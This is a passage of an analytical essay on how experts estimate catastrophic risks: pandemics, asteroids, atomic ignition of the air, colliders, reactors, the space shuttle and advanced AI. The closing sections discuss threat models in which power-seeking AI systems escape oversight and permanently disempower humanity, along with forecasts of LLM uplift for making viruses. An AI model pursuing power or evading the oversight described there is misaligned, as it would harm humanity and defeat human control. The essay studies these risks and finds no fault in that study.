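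Small errors in the exponent matter much more for the extremes than for ordinary epidemics. Suppose an epidemic has killed at least 1,000 people. A power law gives these chances that it kills many more:

| Exponent | At least 1 million deaths | At least 800 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 890 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 126 | 1 in 13,600 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 501 | 1 in 205,000 |

The chance of a million deaths differs 16-fold between the top and bottom rows, and the chance of a global catastrophe differs 230-fold. We can't determine from the data which row is right. The tail parameter was estimated at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, and one standard error either way gives exponents from 0.47 to 0.91.

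The tail may not follow a power law. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a log-normal curve, which also allows very large events but has a finite mean, fits the same 72 epidemics about as well. When Corral generated 72 artificial epidemics from the log-normal curve, they passed the graphical tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of an infinite mean. The power-law exponent also kept rising as Corral raised the threshold, as it would if the data were log-normal. With Corral's fitted values, about 1 in 50 of these epidemics would kill 800 million people under the power law, compared with about 1 in 330 under the log-normal.

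Another approach is to model how pandemics start and spread. *Global health 2050* describes work by Madhav and colleagues, who used historical and biological data to simulate tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics. Such a model can include modern travel and medicine, but its most extreme results depend on assumptions that no recorded pandemic has tested.

### A limit from human survival

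We can set an upper limit on the risk of extinction without knowing anything about the sizes of epidemics. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used only the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is:

e^(−μt)

If the annual extinction rate were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have about a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000 the chance would be about one in a million, and at a rate close to zero survival would be almost certain. Compared with a rate near zero, our survival therefore shifts the odds against 1 in 87,000 by a factor of ten and against 1 in 14,000 by a factor of about a million. The probability that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000 also depends on the prior, so it is not necessarily 90%, but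 very few priors would leave a rate of 1 in 14,000 plausible.

The limit covers all natural causes together, including ones nobody has thought of. An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 0.11% over a century, and 1 in 14,000 is about 0.7%. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the tenfold limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year. These figures don't bound the risk of a global catastrophe short of extinction, because humanity survived both great plagues.

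### Whether survival was the only thing we could observe

Critics object that such calculations suffer from the same selection effect as the nuclear record. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* notes that observers can only find that their species has survived so far, so a record of survival seems to tell us little about how dangerous the past was.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model, to which we can add numbers. Suppose a catastrophe hits 50 of 100 planets like ours, and observers later exist on only 5 of those 50 but on all 50 that escaped. The catastrophe hit half of all the planets, but only 5 of the 55 with observers (9%). The observers would underestimate the danger, and more so for deadlier catastrophes.

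Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limits. They assumed that early humans could study their own past only after some further step, such as developing language or science. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the distortion is small. Even if the step is extremely slow on average, the limit loosens only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because, at a high extinction rate, the few species that reach the step mostly do so early, so their scientists would find a much shorter record of survival than ours.

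The answer changes if the step takes a fixed time. If no species could produce scientists in under 195,000 years, every scientist would find that their species had survived at least that long, and only the last 5,000 years of our record would be evidence about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because it requires near certainty that no species could develop faster. They point out that some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

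They also checked the limits against evidence that depends little on our own survival. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species goes extinct at a rate of at most about 1.8 per million years, and that *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years. There have been about 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. All of these rates are well below 1 in 87,000 a year.

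Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the original objection and argues that there is no such bias in the historical record. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could have observed. A familiar philosophical example supports this position. A prisoner faces fifty marksmen, hears them fire and finds herself alive. She could not have observed her own death, but she should still suspect that they meant to miss, because her survival was far more likely if they did. Similarly, humanity was more likely to survive if the extinction rate was low.

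The toy model includes only planets with observers, while the prisoner treats her own survival as evidence. Choosing one approach over the other changes the natural extinction limit by less than a factor of two, unless science took an almost fixed time to develop.

A more serious weakness for pandemics is that the limit applies only to risks that have not risen. Air travel and large cities may have made natural diseases more dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest using the limit to test such claims. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 a year must believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the strictest limit. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival provide no evidence about the risk from diseases that people design.

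### Engineered pandemics

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, note that no known disease combines the worst levels of transmission, lethality, reach and resistance to treatment, although different diseases have each of these traits. Evolution often works against the combination, since a germ that kills quickly has less time to spread. Biotechnology might remove that protection. With no past cases to count, they estimated the yearly risk of extinction in several ways:

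| Basis | Main steps | Extinction risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference | Median answer of 2% by 2100 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Research on dangerous pathogens | Chance of a pandemic × 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 60 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
| Bioterrorism | Power law with exponent 0.5 | About 1 in 700,000 |
| Biological warfare | Power law with exponent 0.41 | About 1 in 2 million |

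The highest estimate, more than 10,000 times the lowest, comes from an informal survey of people at a conference on global catastrophic risk. The paper describes their answers as probably very subjective and unreliable. The survey's median estimate for extinction from a natural pandemic was 0.05%. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* reports later estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord of 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.01% for natural ones over a century. Ord's estimates also cover permanent losses short of extinction.

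The research estimate starts from a detailed risk assessment, which put the chance that an American laboratory accident causes a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. They then assumed that 1 such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". No evidence in the paper rules out a figure of 1 in 100, which would make the final estimate a hundred times higher.

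For bioterrorism, they assumed one attack a year. With an exponent of 0.5, the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is 5,000,000,000^(−0.5), or about 1 in 70,000. They also assumed that a tenth of such attacks would lead to extinction. An exponent of 0.6 would make the result about nine times smaller. The calculation treats every attack as killing at least one person, but of the 42 bioterrorism incidents on the list they used, only the 2001 anthrax letters killed anyone, and they killed five. The estimate therefore extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude, from five deaths to five billion, and the largest attacks would involve contagious weapons that no terrorist in the data had.

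Millett and Snyder-Beattie present these numbers as rough guides to the order of magnitude, and say the true risk could lie far outside them. Which estimate is used can still affect decisions. If we discount future benefits at 5% a year, prevention costs $1,300 to $52,000 per year of life saved based on the survey answers, which is within what rich countries normally pay for health care. Based on the research estimate, it costs $330,000 to $16 million.

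### Forecasts of AI-enabled biorisk

Artificial intelligence is another change that past outbreaks don't reflect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then estimated how that chance would change if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, gained certain abilities.

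The median expert estimated the starting risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. In the influenza scenario, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

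Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. According to the experts' own answers, this should have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later panel of 77 forecasters. Their median estimate started at 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different members, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but it is unclear how far we can trust people's answers about how a result would change their beliefs.

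Parry and colleagues asked this panel to predict the outcome of a randomised trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use LLMs from mid-2025. The median forecast was that 12% of the first group and 27% of the second would complete all three main tasks. In fact, 6.6% and 5.2% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40% for the group with LLMs, while the superforecasters' median was 16%.

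After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial tested models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of what current ones can do. The trial gave the forecasters some evidence about one step towards an outbreak, but they still had to judge how many people would try, how many would succeed and how far the disease would spread. Before they saw the results, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

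A global catastrophe would kill 8,000 times as many people as an epidemic that kills 100,000. With the exponents of 0.5 and 0.9 used earlier, it would be between 90 and 3,300 times as rare. But those exponents describe natural outbreaks, and a pathogen designed to kill as many people as possible might not follow the same pattern.

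## Physical and engineering estimates made before any accident

The pandemic estimates extend a pattern in past death tolls to sizes nobody has seen, and no theory guarantees that the pattern continues. Some other risks depend mostly on well-understood physics. Astronomers can calculate how often a large asteroid can be expected to hit the Earth, and in the 1940s physicists worked out whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Engineers estimate the risk of reactor and rocket accidents from how often each part fails. Several of these estimates are now old enough to compare with later events.

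### Asteroid impacts

An asteroid more than 140 metres wide could devastate a region, but nobody has recorded one hitting the Earth. To estimate how often they hit, astronomers need to know how many there are and how likely each is to strike in a given year.

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, estimated that there are about 22,800 near-Earth asteroids of this size. Surveys had found 10,502 by mid-2023, which they took to be 46% of the total, the average of three estimates. They then used NASA's orbit software to simulate five million asteroids with realistic orbits for 150 years, and three hit the Earth. Three hits in 750 million asteroid-years is a chance of 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. Multiplying by 22,800 gives a 0.009% chance of an impact each year, or one impact in about 11,000 years.

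Three is a small count, so a standard 95% interval is wide, from about 0.002% to 0.027% a year. But other methods give similar answers. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroid population, gives one impact in 19,000 to 24,000 years. Nugent and colleagues also list estimates going back to 1941 that range from 0.001% to 0.05% a year. The astronomer Ernst Öpik's 1958 estimate of 0.0046% is close to two recent ones of 0.004%, although surveys have found thousands of asteroids since then. If the undiscovered asteroids moved very differently from the known ones, the estimates should have shifted as the surveys improved.

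Astronomers can check the method directly for asteroids about 10 metres wide, which hit often enough for instruments to record the fireballs. The agreement is worse at this size, with *NEOMOD 3* predicting an impact about every 40 years and the fireball record suggesting one every 10. *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (2025) discusses one possible explanation, that a planet's gravity recently tore apart one or more larger asteroids and left fragments on orbits unusually likely to meet the Earth. A fourfold error is small compared with the disagreements over the risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics, but it suggests that estimates could also be wrong for sizes at which nobody has a count of real impacts.

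The same physics gives probabilities for individual asteroids. In 2025 astronomers estimated a 4% chance that 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, would hit the Moon in December 2032. They had predicted where it would cross an imaginary plane near the Earth, with a standard error of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon only if it crossed within a strip 2,630 km wide, centred about 10,000 km from the predicted point. About 4% of a bell curve centred on the predicted point, with that standard error, falls within the strip.

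de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to find the asteroid again in February 2026, when it was too faint for any telescope on the ground. The standard error fell to 720 km, and the strip now lay 28 standard errors away. The asteroid will miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 km. This doesn't make the 4% a mistake. The uncertainty was almost entirely epistemic, and of 25 asteroids with a 4% chance of impact, we should expect 24 to miss.

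A global catastrophe would require a much larger object. *NEOMOD 3* estimates that an asteroid over 1 km wide hits Earth once every 570,000 to 660,000 years, and one over 5 km wide about once every 33 million years. The death toll is much less certain. As with nuclear winter, it would depend on how long dust and soot blocked the sun, and researchers have to test their models against volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests. Even so, this is the best-supported estimate we have for an unprecedented catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the problem being purely physical and argue that the method does not work for AI.

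### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb, which was first tested in July 1945. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. Fusion releases energy, so the burning air might heat the air around it until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who was soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the physicists could not call it impossible because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

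A year later Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report. A fire can spread through the air only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Electrons in very hot air give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them. The report's "safety factor" was the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy production, so any value above 1 meant the fire would go out. They did not know the true fusion rate, so they assumed a very high one, based on the full size of the nuclei. Even at that rate, losses exceeded production at every temperature, although the margin shrank as the air got hotter. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

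Later evidence supports the report. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the one tested in 1945, without igniting the atmosphere. Researchers at the Livermore laboratory calculated in 1979 that no explosion could start a self-spreading reaction in the Earth's air or oceans.

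None of this work produced a probability, but the episode is famous for a figure of about three in a million. The figure comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. By her account, he would have stopped the test if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and the calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, since the 1946 report contains nothing from which to derive one. He asked Bethe, who replied through a colleague that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

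Bethe had earlier given a different explanation. According to Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because Compton never corrected the article. The figure also varies between accounts. Horgan gives one in three million, which is a ninth of three in a million.

People still cite the story as a model. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that the AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark urged companies to do calculations like Compton's before releasing very powerful systems. But the good evidence for the bomb's safety came from comparing the energy gained and lost, and Compton's number added nothing to that evidence.

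### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven, New York, in 2000, some people worried that it could destroy the Earth. The main fear concerned strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might turn every nucleus they touched into the same kind of matter. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. Both had theoretical reasons to think dangerous strangelets could not exist, but they also looked for evidence that did not depend entirely on theory.

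Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years, in collisions similar to those planned for the collider at Brookhaven. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets at any substantial rate, the Moon would probably be gone. One group used the Moon's survival to calculate upper limits on the chance of catastrophe during the collider's ten-year run. The limits ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 billion, depending on how pessimistic the group's assumptions were. Another group used the observed rate of exploding stars and got a main limit of 1 in 50 million.

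Kent points out that all these results are upper limits rather than estimates, and are consistent with a risk of exactly zero. The problem was that the physicists presented the limits as reassuring in themselves. In an early version of its review, the Moon group wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive at the time, a risk that high would mean 600,000 expected deaths. Even the limit of 1 in 50 million allows 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. After his criticism, the Moon group withdrew its claim that the limits were sufficient and relied on the theoretical arguments.

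When the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed another problem, which was that the reviews had not accounted for the selection effect discussed earlier for human survival. They corrected for it and estimated the risk at below one in a trillion a year, so the reviews' conclusion still held.

The review for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the more powerful machine near Geneva, combined several arguments to address the worry about microscopic black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that any such black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, in which case the Earth would have trapped the ones that cosmic rays make, with visible results. If they neither evaporated nor stayed charged, those capable of quickly consuming the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars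 that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk.

Both colliders ran for years without harm, but that barely helps us judge the estimates, because we would have expected to survive whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 10⁻⁴⁰.

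### The chance that the argument is wrong

A probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ can describe what happens if the physics is right. It can't be a sensible credence for a person who might have the physics wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this point into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

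A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that is one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, we still think catastrophe unlikely, and put that at one in a thousand too. The calculation is:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

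The resulting probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so it would hardly change if the reported risk were one in a trillion.

The chance that a safety argument is flawed may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. One of the Brookhaven analyses has about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

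"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible errors in a risk estimate into three kinds: errors of calculation, model and theory. An error of calculation destroyed a Mars probe in 1999, when one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An error in the model affected the Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. The physicist Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. Castle Bravo gives some reason to doubt the earlier calculation that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, because the same laboratory made the error while working on a closely related problem and knowing the stakes were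 high.

Doubt about the argument behind a reported risk of one in a billion can raise the estimate noticeably, but can lower it by at most one in a billion. When the reported risk is 30%, a flaw in the argument could mean that the true risk is either higher or lower. Doubt about a claim that disaster is nearly certain would lower the estimate, because there is almost no room to raise it.

Another objection is that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil seems no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it, so the two risks cancel. They also accept that their own argument may be wrong. If there is a 90% chance that we should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right, the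 combined probability is still about one in ten million.

The formula's weak point is P(X | not A). If we find an error in a proof that something is safe, how dangerous we should think it is depends on what we believed before reading the proof, because the error does not show that it is dangerous. If we change this input in the example from one in a thousand to one in a million, the answer falls from one in a million to two in a billion. The formula is useful for showing that a very small estimate is overconfident, but not for finding a better one.

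Ord and colleagues assessed the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) by asking what we would have to believe to accept the risk. If we would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had yet justified a figure that low. Independent safety arguments can reduce the problem, because all of them would have to fail together, and Ord and colleagues praised the LHC review for combining three.

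### Reactors and the space shuttle

The collider probabilities are too small to test, but engineers have made estimates that a few decades of experience could contradict. In 1975 a team led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen published a study of American nuclear power for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. No commercial water-cooled reactor in the country had yet suffered a meltdown. The team combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators using event trees and fault trees, the methods that Barrett and colleagues later applied to false alarms. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

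In 1978 a review committee could not tell whether such figures were too high or too low, but found that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years, so at Rasmussen's rate the chance of a meltdown by then was about 2.5%.

The record since then looks better or worse depending on what we count:

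| Record to 2026 | Reactor-years (approximate) | Meltdowns | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |
| World, counting accidents | 20,000 | 3 | 1 | 8% |
| World, counting reactors | 20,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.4% |

The three accidents are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted after a single tsunami. Counts that include lesser fuel damage in early reactors are higher. The American record, which covers the kind of reactor the team studied, is consistent with its estimate. The worldwide record suggests a rate three to five times as high, but Chernobyl had a very different design. At Fukushima, one flood disabled the backup power for several reactors, and a calculation that treats failures as independent does not account for that kind of danger. By either record, the estimate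 was probably within a factor of ten of the truth, which is far closer than we can expect for most of the risks covered so far.

The study also correctly found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had been regulators' main concern. This finding was more useful than the estimate of total risk. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault, a valve stuck open, and operators made it worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water.

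The space shuttle is a much clearer example of a failed estimate. *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. According to Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), NASA's managers told the commission investigating the accident that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch. At that rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose one. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100.

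NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. Exactly two losses were about 260,000 times more likely under the engineers' figure than under the managers'. By Bayes's theorem, someone who had initially favoured the managers' figure by 1,000 to 1 should therefore now favour the engineers' by about 260 to 1.

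This comparison slightly favors the engineers, because Feynman asked them after the first loss. The 110 flights after *Challenger*, one of which was lost, are a fairer test. The chance of losing exactly one was 37% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 and 0.11% if it was 1 in 100,000, so the result is still more than 300 times as likely under the higher estimate. Two losses are too few to show whether the true risk was 1 in 40 or 1 in 150, but they are enough to reject 1 in 100,000.

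### *Challenger* as a guide to AI risk

Price draws a lesson about AI from the *Challenger* accident. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected angrily, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. Price thinks the editors of *Nature* made a similar mistake in 2023 when they dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering, although many leading scientists in the field took the risk seriously.

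Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could wipe out humanity. The expert panel quoted at the start put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 at 0.3%, which is about 30,000 times that limit. If we accept Price's limit, we don't need to decide between 0.3% and 25% before taking the risk seriously, though we would still need to decide before choosing how much to spend or what to give up.

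Price concedes that the Challenger case differs from AI in several ways. The Thiokol engineers had worked on the system they expected to fail, while major figures in AI disagree about the danger, and the system some of them fear does not yet exist. NASA also had people whose job was to hear such warnings, even if they handled this one badly, and AI has no equivalent institution. Price adds that the stakes are far larger with AI, which strengthens the case for caution.

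Price is less convincing when he says that the shuttle and AI cases differ only in how strongly evidence supports the probabilities. Nobody had run large statistical trials on the shuttle, but the engineers had data from 24 earlier flights, including some on which hot gas had damaged the seals, and they could chill a piece of rubber and watch how slowly it sprang back. They were also warning about a particular part on a particular morning, and nobody can yet describe the failure of a future AI system in that detail. Price also responds to the worry that his principle would forbid almost anything by saying that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny, which assumes that those probabilities deserve some trust.

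*Challenger* is also a case chosen with hindsight. We remember the engineers' warning because they were right. Teller was equally well qualified, and his worry about the atmosphere concerned a far worse outcome, but it was groundless. The physicists still did as Price recommends and took a remote possibility seriously enough to calculate it. They could settle the question because they knew which reaction to fear and which measurements would show whether it could spread.

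## AI catastrophe: estimates from multi-step arguments

No existing measurement can settle whether people could lose control of an advanced AI system, so some researchers break an argument for catastrophe into steps and give each step a probability. Hellman's calculation for a crisis over Cuba had the same form, but two of his four steps rested on historical events, whereas every step in the AI arguments rests mainly on judgement.

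### Multiplying conditional probabilities

As in an event tree, each step's probability is conditional on the steps before it. For a catastrophe that requires A, B and C, the calculation is:

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Suppose a traveller will miss her ferry if her train is late and she can't find a taxi. Trains are late on 20% of days. Taxis are scarce on 15% of all days, but on 60% of days when a train is late, because hundreds of passengers want one at once. Her chance of missing the ferry is therefore 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. Multiplying 20% by 15% gives only 3%, because it ignores the link between late trains and scarce taxis.

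She could also miss the ferry by oversleeping, which this calculation leaves out. So even a correct product is only the probability of the outcome happening in one particular way.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he wrote in 2021 as an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considers AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. Advanced systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. Planning systems make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategically aware systems model the world accurately enough to predict what they could do with more power. He worries that APS systems might seek power because it is useful for almost any objective,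 including ones their makers never intended.

The argument has six premises, all with a deadline of 2070. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
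| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways, with serious effects | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. A commenter in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of the work, quotes him calling it a "highly-unstable, subjective estimate". He would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises.

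The result is sensitive to small changes in the premises' probabilities when they all go in the same direction. Raising premises 1 and 4 from 65% to 75%, premise 2 from 80% to 92%, and premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 46% doubles the result to 10%. Few people could explain why 46% is a worse estimate than 40% for premise 3 or 5. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later. He published no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had revised.

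Rob Bensinger, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which he thought was far too high. Low probabilities do need as much support as high ones, but his objection isn't evidence for any particular number, since a 50% estimate would need support too.

### What the reviewers put in

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. Twelve gave overall figures, ten of them by name. The table shows nine of these with Carlsmith's own, and the three premises that best show where they differ:

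| Reviewer | APS systems feasible (1) | Safe ones much harder to build (3) | Humanity loses power (5) | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
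| Neel Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |

Nate Soares, a colleague of Bensinger's, gave more than 77%. The two anonymous reviewers gave 2% and less than 0.001%. The highest figure is nearly four million times the lowest.

Thorstad and Kokotajlo almost agree about when APS systems will be feasible. Their estimates differ by a factor of 750 on whether safe systems will be much harder to build, and by a factor of 190 on whether humanity would lose power. Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted a positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and doubted that people could lose control permanently. Kokotajlo expected governments and companies to respond poorly, and saw many ways the world might get no useful warning beforehand. Aschenbrenner thought that people would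 correct misbehaving systems fairly easily unless progress was very sudden, and that the values of uncorrected systems would probably be only slightly wrong.

Splitting the argument into premises has shown where these people disagree and which estimates new evidence should change, though it has not brought their views closer together. AI has advanced quickly since they wrote, and the low figures for premise 1 now look hard to defend. If we set that premise to 100% and keep the others fixed, Carlsmith's estimate rises only to 8%, while Wallace's rises from 2% to 17%, because Wallace's original estimate was low mainly due to doubt that such AI would arrive by the date in premise 1. The other premises may need to change too, since the behavior of real systems should also affect our view of how hard it is to make them safe.

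### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turned the method around. They list the ways in which humanity could survive AI and ask how likely all of them are to fail. There are four:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it so.
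- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying us.

This is a "Swiss cheese" model, a picture from accident research in which each barrier has holes and an accident happens only if something passes through all of them. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first barrier fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. The paper works through several sets of chances that each barrier holds:

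| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

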